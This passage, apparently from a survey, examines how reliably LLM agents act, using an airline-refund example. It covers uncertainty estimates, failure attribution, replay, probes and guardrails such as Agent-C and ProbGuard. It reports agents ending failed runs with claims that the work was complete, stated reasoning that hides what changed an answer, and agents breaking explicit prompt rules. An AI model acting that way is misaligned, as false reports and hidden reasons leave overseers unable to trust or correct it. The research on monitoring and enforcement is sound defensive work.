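Confidence reported at the end of a task comes too late to stop a wrong refund. The airline needs an estimate while the agent is still working, so that the agent can ask a question or call a colleague before it pays. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, distinguish the uncertainty of a single turn from that of a whole run. If uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread over the possible outcomes, the total for a run of $T$ turns is a sum:

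$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{start}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[U(a_i \mid \text{past}) + U(o_i \mid a_i, \text{past})\right].$$

The first term covers the task and the customer's opening request. Each later turn adds the uncertainty of the agent's action $a_i$ and of the observation $o_i$ that follows.

Such a sum can only grow as the conversation continues. If a customer has two bookings and the agent asks which one to refund, the question and the answer both add to the sum, even though they make a mistake less likely. Oh and colleagues argue that adding or averaging uncertainty over steps, which works for a model reasoning alone, may be unsuitable for an agent that can gather information.

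There are three common ways to estimate the uncertainty of an agent's actions. One is to use the probabilities of the tokens it writes, which takes no extra computation, but many companies don't release these probabilities for their best models. Another is to sample several responses and compare them, which works with any model but takes a lot of computation when done at every turn. The third is to ask the model for its confidence, which takes little computation, but no theory guarantees that the answer reflects its real chance of success.

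Oh and colleagues tested token-based measures and stated confidence on τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as agents in retail and telecom tasks. They averaged the estimates over each run and checked how well the averages separated successes from failures. Token-based measures had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66, and stated confidence between 0.52 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. None of these measures is reliable enough for deciding when to interrupt an agent. The test included only the agent's own actions, so estimates that also account for unclear customers and unreliable tools may work better.

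An agent's closing message cannot replace such an estimate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of ten models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

### Newer evidence on the plateau

*SkillForgeBench* (2026) shows faster progress in how well agents meet constraints from written skill specifications. Scores rose by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points per month of release date. This is evidence against a general standstill, but the scores measure average performance, which can rise while results still vary from run to run.

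An agent's performance can improve without the agent becoming reliable. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that replacing Llama 3.3 70B with the newer Llama 4 Maverick in a supply-chain simulation cut total costs by 82%, but the results remained unstable.

The latest models still have trouble repeating their successes on hard tasks. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven models 100 software tasks written by experienced engineers, with five runs per task. These are the results of the two leading models:

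| Model | Average score (with partial credit) | Full credit at least once | Full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 tasks | 9 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 tasks | 15 tasks |

Opus 5.5 would be the better choice for a team that can review five attempts and pick one. Astra looks better for unattended work, though a gap of six tasks could be due to chance. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the tasks because current models find them difficult, so both models are probably more consistent on routine work. They tested no older models, so their results can't show whether consistency has improved.

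Agents also look less robust to tool faults when the fault is ambiguous. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added hazards to tasks from a simulated set of nine apps. In one version, the agent tries to make a change and receives a server error that doesn't show whether the change went through. The agent should check before doing anything else, because trying again may pay someone twice and giving up may leave a payment unmade. Among the weaker models, this hazard alone turned 34% of previous successes into failures. That corresponds to a robustness of about 0.66, compared with scores near 1 in the milder test.

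The other hazards include unauthorised requests and planted instructions, which test whether agents stay within their limits. With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Retrying rarely made up for the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the original tasks in a single attempt, but only 44% of the altered ones when given four attempts at each. The failures were therefore mostly systematic, and a high pass@k on the original tasks would not have predicted them.

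*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The rough guide given earlier, which multiplies a fixed success rate per step, would therefore overestimate success on long tasks if the rate came from short ones. Agents in the study rarely recovered after a first error, so earlier mistakes probably caused some of the decline.

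### Minimum thresholds for deployment

Companies can also use reliability metrics as conditions that an agent must meet before they deploy it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft led by MLCommons, a non-profit organisation. A profile states what an agent may do, in which setting and under which controls, and gives evidence that it stays within those bounds. Before testing begins, the bank sets minimum results, called floors. The draft recommends the metrics of Rabanser and colleagues but keeps them separate, because a combined score could hide a critical failure. An agent that misses a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance.

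In one of the draft's examples, an agent reviews alerts about possible financial crime and recommends what to do. It must never attempt to close a case, file a report with a regulator or contact a customer, or invent facts in its written accounts. An airline could similarly require its agent to reach a pass^5 of at least 0.90 on routine refunds and never to issue a refund without an identity check.

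Testing whether an agent meets a standard of zero violations takes many runs. An agent that breaks a rule in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation. A clean record over 100 runs therefore rules out only violation rates above roughly 3%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many repetitions are needed.

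Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision. They also warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

The evidence also goes out of date. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. If the model, a prompt or a tool changes, someone has to retest the affected parts. The profiles in Hsu and colleagues' examples expire after a month, or sooner if the system changes materially. Under this rule, an airline would repeat its tests after every model update, even if the new model had a higher success rate.

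## How single decisions are explained from traces, stated reasoning and model internals

If the airline's agent refunds the wrong customer, the airline has to find the step that led to the payment before it can fix anything. It would also like to know why the model took that step. The recorded trajectory, which debuggers call the trace, helps it find the step. The reason is harder to establish, because the evidence for it comes from what the model wrote before acting and from activity inside the network.

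### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) posed it as a task for language models and introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people labelled the agent and step at fault. The runs come from systems where several agents share the work, such as a planner that gives instructions to a web searcher. A step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would have let the run succeed, and the label goes to the earliest such step. For example, if an agent misreads booking K7 as K1 and later refunds K1, correcting either step would have let the run succeed, so the label goes to the misreading.

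Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave Who&When traces to recent models and asked for the step at fault:

| Model | Correct step, short traces | Correct step, long traces | Correct agent, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |
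| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |

The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so random guessing would find the step roughly 11% and 3% of the time. The models do much better, but on long traces they would still send a developer to the wrong step most of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short and 28 long traces. If so, one long trace changes a model's score by 3.6 points, and the differences between these models don't mean much.

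Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. They collected 220 failures with complete inputs, tool logs and system descriptions. When given the correct answer to each task, a model that could search these records found the right step in 30.3% of cases, compared with about 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. Without the correct answer, its accuracy with the full records was 26.1%.

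In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) found that eight models named the exact step in only 9% to 15% of artificial traces but came within one step in 77% to 94%. They suspect that step boundaries differed between the models' answers and the labels. A one-step miss would matter little to an engineer reading the log, but in a short trace, a guess near the middle also has a good chance of landing within one step.

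### Failures with more than one cause

The labels for which steps contributed to a failure are uncertain. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every such step in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts had different correct strategies in mind. For instance, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

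Many runs also contain several mistakes. *CatchBench* (2026) describes TRAIL, an annotated collection with 841 errors in 148 traces, or almost six per trace. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own point of failure. GPT-5 matched the label in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the clear ones. Uncertain labels therefore explain only part of the low accuracy, since GPT-5 still missed almost half of the clear cases.

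In and colleagues go further and argue that the earlier benchmarks, rather than the models, were at fault. They asked each model for its diagnosis three times, ranked the steps by how often it identified them as faulty, and compared the result with a ranking by expert votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Its rankings for long runs therefore still differed considerably from the experts'. Combining the diagnoses of three different models raised the score for long runs to 0.50.

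Benchmarks also differ in which error they count as the cause of a failure. Suppose a second agent at the airline must check the booking against the customer's name before each payment, and it misses the mix-up between K7 and K1. Under the Who&When definition, the misreading caused the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the failed check, because the run could still have recovered until then. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences throughout the field and warns that they make methods hard to compare.

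Researchers can avoid disputed labels by inserting an error into a run themselves, so that its location is certain. CatchBench describes a successor to Who&When with 12,326 trajectories made this way. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make by themselves.

### Replaying a run from an altered step

Testers can use replay to check a suspicion about a step by experimenting on the full agent. They restore the situation just before the step, substitute another action and let the agent continue. If success becomes more likely, the new action caused the improvement.

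Because agents behave differently from run to run, a success after the change could be luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore compares the altered action with a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same procedure. With $k$ continuations of each version, the score is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{original}}}{k},$$

where $S_{\text{altered}}$ and $S_{\text{original}}$ are the numbers of continuations that succeed after the altered and the original action. Suppose the airline agent succeeds in four of five continuations after the right lookup and in two of five after its original lookup. The effect is then 40 percentage points, half of what the four successes alone would suggest. With only five continuations per version, which is the number ReplayRCA uses, the standard error in this example is about 28 points. Fifty continuations would reduce it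 to about 9.

Testers can also resample the step from the agent's own policy instead of choosing a replacement. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this many times to see how much the outcome depends on that decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) prefers resampling a step to deleting it, because the agent would never encounter a history with a missing step in actual use. It also points out that some steps affect the outcome only through the agent's later choices. For example, if the airline agent opens an outdated page of fare rules, no bookings change, but the agent may refuse a valid refund two steps later.

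Ma and colleagues used a model to suggest which step was faulty and write a correction, then reran the system from that step. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of web and research tasks and 28% on another. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed explanations and left the rest undecided. *CausalFlow* (2026), tested on four benchmarks, also reports that editing individual steps can repair many failures.

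A successful repair doesn't prove that the edited step caused the original failure. If the correction tells the airline agent to refund €240 on K7, the run will probably succeed wherever the earlier mistake was. A failed repair doesn't rule the step out either, because the correction may have been poor. These problems may help explain why replay raised the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' attributions only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more cases out of 220.

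The replayed run must also start from the same state as the original. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this on 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, by rerunning the recorded code without calling a model. With the original experimenters' declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed outputs, database changes and test verdict. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68.

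Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed the checks, the printed text first differed in the expiry time of a login token, and 24 of those runs still ended with the right database and verdict. The other four runs printed the same outputs and received the same verdict, but their databases contained different records. ReplayRCA requires every observation to match exactly before it changes an action, which in an environment like AppWorld would reject many usable replays and accept some with a different hidden state. A live airline service is even harder to replay, because nobody can return a customer or a bank transfer to an earlier state.

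### Labels for control decisions

Knowing that step 3 was wrong doesn't tell the airline what kind of mistake it was. *AgentAtlas* proposes six labels for what an agent should do at any point:

| Decision | Invented example for the airline agent |
|---|---|
| Act | The customer has passed the identity check and the fare is refundable |
| Ask | The customer has two bookings and hasn't named one |
| Refuse | The customer wants another passenger's card details |
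| Stop | The refund has already gone through |
| Confirm | The customer wants to cancel a ticket that can't be reinstated |
| Recover | The agent notices that it opened the wrong booking |

These labels can separate faults that a success rate combines. For example, an agent that refunds one of two bookings without asking needs a different fix from an agent that keeps asking after the customer has answered.

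Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave eight models 684 short situations and asked for the right decision. When the prompt listed the six options, seven of the models agreed with the reference label 87% to 95% of the time. To test the effect of listing the options, the researchers used 400 short traces covering nine types of error, such as choosing the wrong tool or ignoring a constraint. When the prompt listed the possible labels, agreement ranged from 69% to 95%. When the models had to describe the error in their own words, and a program with a model as backup matched each description to a label, agreement fell to between 54% and 62%, a drop of 14 to 40 points for individual models.

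A menu of labels can therefore make a model look better at diagnosis than it is, since the model only has to recognise the answer. But the matching procedure may also have misclassified some good descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the items and their labels, and no human checked a sample, so the study illustrates a risk but doesn't measure how large it is in real traces. The models also judged descriptions of situations rather than acting in them, so a model that selects "confirm" from a menu might still cancel the ticket without asking when it runs as an agent.

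### Succeeding without knowing the environment

An agent may also reach its goal with little understanding of its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures this understanding with Task2Quiz. Agents completed tasks in text-based games, such as fetching an object from a locked room. They then used their record of the run to answer questions about the rooms, including where objects were, how rooms connected and which key fitted which lock. The benchmark has 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. A program generates the correct answers from the game's data, so no model has to grade the agents' responses.

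GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of the tasks but answered only 50.23% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed about half as many tasks (34.38%) but answered more questions correctly (58.55%). GPT-5.1 did best on questions about where objects were (62.5%) and worst on questions about properties such as whether a box was locked (35.9%), which an agent often discovers only by trying to open the box. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents explored too little.

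The scoring makes this conclusion less certain. If an agent's run could not have revealed a fact, the benchmark labels the question as unanswerable for that agent but still counts it in the total. An agent that gets stuck early sees less, so more of its questions are unanswerable. Qwen's higher score may partly reflect a tendency to answer that it can't tell, rather than better knowledge of the rooms. Comparing the agents only on questions that both had the evidence to answer would show whether it does.

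The results show that success on a set of tasks is weak evidence of wider knowledge. They are consistent with the theorem that broadly competent agents must have a world model, because an agent can complete one task by knowing a single route. The quiz measures what an agent can report after a run, but it can't establish which of those facts, if any, guided the agent's actions.

### Whether stated reasoning gives the real reason

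Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not reflect what determined the action. Stated reasoning is called faithful if it does. In a common test, researchers give a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

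Anthropic reported such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When hints changed the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Comparing answers with and without the hint gives causal evidence of its influence, but the questions were multiple-choice, so the rates don't carry over directly to agents that act for many steps. The results show that reasoning can look complete while omitting something that changed the answer. In the airline example, a customer's angry message may still have influenced a refund even if the log mentions only the fare rules. Investigators who reconstruct incidents from transcripts face the same difficulty.

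*Project Ariadne* (2026) tests faithfulness by changing the reasoning itself. It replaces one statement with a contradictory one, reruns the agent from that point and checks whether the final answer changes. In the airline's case, a tester could replace "this fare is refundable" with "this fare is not refundable". If the agent then refuses the refund, the statement influenced the decision. If it still grants the refund, the statement may have been irrelevant, or the agent may have looked at the booking again and corrected the planted error. The later reasoning might show which happened, but relying on it would assume the faithfulness that the test is meant to check.

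Faithful reasoning also wouldn't guarantee a matching action. In the bandit experiments described earlier, Gemma2 often identified the right arm in its reasoning but then chose another.

### Probes and interventions on model internals

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some fact from them. In its simplest form it computes

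$$s(x) = w^{\top}x + b,$$

where $x$ holds the activations and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from labelled examples. A high score $s(x)$ means that the fact is probably present. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the fact, which is a correlation. To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers intervene by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

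An early example of both methods used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Their probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. This is causal evidence that the network tracks the state of the board and uses it to predict moves.

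Similar experiments have found signs of planning and value estimates in general-purpose language models. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated candidate rhyme words before it began the second line of a couplet. Suppressing the word "rabbit" made the model end the line with a different rhyme. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 70B on simple decision problems and found activations that tracked the expected future reward of an action. Changing these activations affected the model's behaviour. Both studies used short tasks in a single prompt, so they don't show that an agent forms a plan at the start of a long job and keeps to it.

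Zheng and colleagues had seven small open models read traces from other agents, and trained probes on the models' activations to identify the step at fault. On short traces, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step at most 14.3% of the time when prompted, while a probe on its activations found it 47.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that models' activations often contain information about which step failed even when their answers don't identify it.

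This comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled failures and the prompted model had no such training. Some of the probe's advantage could come from regularities in the labels, for example if decisive errors tend to occur early or in the planner's messages. A classifier given only each step's position and the agent's name would be a fairer baseline. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that models' ordinary activations separate root-cause steps from other steps only to a limited degree, and trained an additional network to sharpen the difference.

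Zheng and colleagues also intervened in the model. They used labelled traces to identify "locator" attention heads, which tend to attend to the failing step, and "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number the model outputs. They then took a vote among the locator heads and fed the result into the writer heads. This raised exact-step accuracy above that of the best prompt for all seven models on both short and long traces. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 14.3% to 30.2% on short traces but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on long ones. The experiment shows that a signal inside the model can produce better answers when researchers connect it to the output, but not that the model normally relies on that signal. The airline couldn't use this finding to explain a refund its own agent had made.

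### Good predictions from an incoherent world model

A network can predict well without having learned how its world works, although the Othello result might suggest otherwise. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always produced legal turns and reached the destination. The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' outputs. It contained streets that don't exist, some of them in physically impossible places.

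The errors mattered when the researchers forced occasional detours. Networks trained on efficient routes then often failed to find a valid way to the destination. A network trained on random journeys did better, probably because its training data included more of the unusual positions a detour can lead to.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), found a similar gap in physics. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation.

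These tests change the task and measure the effect on behaviour, so they can expose a faulty world model without access to activations. The networks were small and specialised, and the results may not apply to a large language model whose training data covers both streets and gravity. But the same kind of test would work on the airline's agent. A tester could block the usual route to a refund, for example by disabling one lookup tool, and see whether the agent finds another permitted way to complete the request.

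## Guardrails, how they are enforced and what can be proved about them

Finding the step that caused a wrong refund doesn't recover the money, so the airline needs a guardrail that acts before the refund tool runs. Guardrails range from a sentence in the prompt to software that makes the forbidden action impossible, and they differ in what anyone can prove about them.

### Five layers of protection

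The simplest protection is an instruction in the prompt, such as "verify the customer's identity before any refund". *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break such instructions. Between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one explicit rule in the prompt, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the user was trying to cause a violation. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the rate was 52% with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5.

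The second layer is training, in which developers reward a model for following instructions and refusing harmful requests. This makes violations rarer, but the model still samples its actions, so good behaviour in training can't prove that it will never take a particular action.

The third layer is a second model that judges the agent's actions. DynaGuard, for example, reads the company's policy in plain English and decides whether the agent is following it. Other systems combine a model with rules. In GuardAgent, a model writes the guardrail's code, and in ShieldAgent, a model retrieves and runs the relevant policy checks. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) says that ShieldAgent also uses probabilities to weigh how relevant each rule is. Hong and colleagues class both GuardAgent and ShieldAgent as model-based, because a mistake by the model can leave out a necessary check.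 If a person reviewed GuardAgent's code and fixed it before use, the result would belong to the fourth layer.

Symbolic guardrails are explicit rules, and ordinary code checks an agent's action against them before the action runs. The same action in the same circumstances always gets the same result, so engineers can test a rule thoroughly and sometimes prove what it prevents.

The last layer limits the agent's permissions. An agent without a refund tool can't issue a refund, however bad its reasoning, unless another tool has the same effect. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that a model never execute actions itself. The model submits a proposal with a justification, and separate software checks the proposal against the real state of the system before carrying it out. In the paper's own benchmark for cloud infrastructure, policy rules stopped 93% of unsafe proposals and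 a consistency check stopped the other 7%, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The safety argument assumes that every change passes through this software. The airline could apply the same idea by having the refund tool take the amount from the booking database instead of from the agent.

### A refund rule checked step by step

"No refund before identity is verified" is a temporal constraint, because it depends on the order of actions. Let $a_t$ be the action at step $t$ and $o_{t+1}$ the observation that follows it. For every booking $b$, the rule is

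$$\forall t:\; a_t = \text{refund}(b) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\; a_{t'} = \text{check}(\text{owner}(b)) \,\wedge\, o_{t'+1} = \text{passed}.$$

In words, if the agent refunds a booking at some step, then it must have run an identity check on that booking's owner at an earlier step, and the check must have passed. The guardrail only has to remember which customers have passed. The table applies it to three runs:

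| Run | Proposed action | Checks passed so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Look up K7 | None | Allow |
| | Check K7's owner | None | Allow |
| | Refund K7 | K7's owner | Allow |
| Illegal, no check | Look up K7 | None | Allow |
| | Refund K7 | None | Block |
| Illegal, wrong person | Check K1's owner | None | Allow |
| | Refund K7 | K1's owner | Block |

In the last run, a customer passes the identity check for their own booking and then asks for a refund on someone else's. A looser rule that required only some identity check would allow the refund. The guardrail must also get the booking owner's name from the airline's database, because the agent's own text could be wrong.

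### How AgentSpec states a rule

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced, is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one of their examples, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A version for the airline might be:

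```
rule @verify_before_refund
trigger issue_refund
check !identity_verified
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition `identity_verified` stands for code that the airline has to supply, and the rule is only as reliable as that code. A rule can also respond by running a predefined action or by having the language model examine its own plan, though with self-examination the outcome would again depend on a model's judgment.

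Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec, using rules of this kind, stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action in ten categories of simulated household tasks. They also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. For the household tasks, o1's rules had a precision of 96% but a recall of 71%, meaning that few of their alarms were false but they missed more than a quarter of the hazards.

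### How Agent-C turns rules into logic

Agent-C goes further by proving that each tool call fits the rules before the agent makes it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its rule language, which has terms such as Before and After. The refund rule would be a Before rule, and "after opening a file, close it" is an After rule. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic and adds the calls made so far and the proposed call as facts. It then passes everything to a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements true together.

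The solver looks for a way to continue the run that satisfies every rule. If the agent proposes a refund without the required earlier check, no later action can make up for the missing check, so Agent-C rejects the call. If the agent opens a file that it must later close, it can still satisfy the rule by closing the file, so Agent-C allows the call.

After rejecting a call from an open model, Agent-C can discard the call's text, lower the probability of repeating the violation and generate a new call from that point. Companies with closed models don't release the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C prompts those models again from the beginning. Both methods enforce the rules, but the small model Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks with the first method and 37% with the second.

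Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has followed the rules so far, any call that Agent-C lets through keeps it that way. They assume that nothing else changes the tools' data in the meantime. They then tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with three trials of each. The table shows how often each agent broke a rule and how often it completed a task without breaking one:

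| Model and guardrail | Retail: violations | Retail: completed | Airline: violations | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 62.3% | 25.5% | 64.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 22.9% | 9.6% | 30.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 15.9% | 37.4% | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 0% | 53.3% | 0% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 7.0% | 76.5% | 30.0% | 42.0% |
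| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 8.1% | 71.0% | 28.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 0% | 73.6% | 0% | 42.8% |

The 100% conformance that Kamath and colleagues report applies to the rules they wrote and the two benchmarks they used. The proof predicts this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. They also wrote the AgentSpec rules for the comparison, so the violations that remained with AgentSpec may partly reflect how they wrote those rules.

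The gains in completed tasks are harder to interpret, because a run that finishes the job but breaks a rule doesn't count as completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 3.9 points on retail tasks with Agent-C, but it had broken a rule in 7.0% of its unguarded runs, so the whole gain could come from runs that would have finished the job anyway and now did so without breaking a rule. Agent-C apparently didn't make the stronger models less useful, but the table can't show that it made them better at finishing the job.

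The airline results are even weaker evidence, because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of these tasks and Qwen3-32B with Agent-C completed slightly fewer. On retail tasks, an agent that does nothing passes only 6%, so the rise from 25.5% to 53.3% is much better evidence that the guarded agent did useful work.

The checks also take time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guardrail. DynaGuard was slightly slower than Agent-C because it runs a second model.

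### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

Blocking an action at the last moment can stop a refund, but it can't prevent every danger. In an example from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot has been away for nine minutes and needs two to walk back, it will break the rule whatever it does. A monitor has to intervene earlier, when the risk is starting to grow.

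The researchers' monitor, ProbGuard, learns this risk from recorded runs. Experts first choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state, and ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another. In one set of runs, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability is 17%. ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every possible transition so that those missing from the records don't get a probability of zero. The transition probabilities form a Markov chain, which ProbGuard uses to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. It intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

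The calculation is easy to follow in an invented airline case. Before the identity check, the agent's next step leads to a passed check 80% of the time, a failed check 18% of the time and a refund without any check 2% of the time. After a failed check, it pays anyway 10% of the time, starts again 50% of the time and calls a colleague 40% of the time. If a passed check or a call to a colleague ends the danger, the chances of an improper refund before the check ($r_N$) and after a failed one ($r_F$) satisfy

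$$r_N = 0.02 + 0.18\, r_F, \qquad r_F = 0.10 + 0.50\, r_N.$$

The solution is $r_N \approx 0.04$ and $r_F \approx 0.12$. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of staying safe would do nothing at first but step in after a failed check, before the agent had proposed a refund.

In household tasks, prompting the agent again at such moments reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did unguarded. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it completed fewer tasks than with prompting. These reductions are relative to the unguarded agent, so if 40 of 100 unguarded runs were unsafe, about 14 would remain unsafe with prompting and about 2 with halting. In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms, and up to 39 seconds ahead with stricter thresholds.

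Wang, Poskitt and colleagues can also bound the error caused by learning from a limited number of runs. The bound applies only to the agent that produced those runs, so if the airline replaces the model, the old frequencies may no longer apply. The chain also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past. This may not hold if, for example, a robot that has ignored two warnings is more likely to ignore a third, but the facts don't record the earlier warnings.

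### What blocking can enforce

Computer scientists studied enforcement long before language models. They call a rule a safety property if every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and nothing later in the run can repair it. "No refund before identity is verified" is a safety property, because the agent breaks it irreparably as soon as it refunds K7 without a check. A guardrail can therefore enforce the rule by blocking any action that would break it.

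"The customer is eventually answered" is a different kind of rule, called a liveness property. An agent that hasn't answered after 50 steps could still answer at step 51, so no finite beginning of a run can break the rule. Blocking can only prevent actions, so it can't produce the missing answer either.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this classical theory to agents that use tools. It models a guardrail as a gate that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. A gate is sound if the executed actions never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it does not interfere with runs that follow the rule. Transparency is needed because a gate that blocked every action would be sound for any safety rule but useless.

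Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory and information to recognise every permitted beginning of a run. In Ray's model, the memory consists of a fixed number of stored values and a set of counters. For example, a gate can enforce a daily limit on refunds per customer because it needs only one counter for each customer and day.

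The theorem assumes that the gate is deterministic, that the facts it looks up are correct and that a blocked action has no outside effect. The first assumption is reasonable for ordinary code. The second may not hold when a model supplies the facts, for instance by judging whether an email contains private data.

One of Ray's examples is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation might never come, and the gate can't reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment and release it when the confirmation arrives, but a gate that must decide immediately can't. The airline could avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment, which turns the rule into a safety property.

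Adding a deadline helps only if it is measured in actions. A gate can enforce "answer within ten actions" by allowing only an answer as the tenth action, but it can't enforce "answer within ten minutes" because time passes even when the agent does nothing. To enforce a time limit, the scaffold would need a timer that sends a standard reply or calls a member of staff, which supplies an action instead of blocking one.

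Agent-C has the same limit. If an agent tries to finish before it has met an After rule, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error, but it can't carry out the missing step. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rejects a final answer if any required step is missing and prompts the agent to continue. Together with advice at each step, this raised average task success by 24.1% across 15 types of task. However, the agent can ignore the prompt, so the method doesn't guarantee that it will complete the missing steps.

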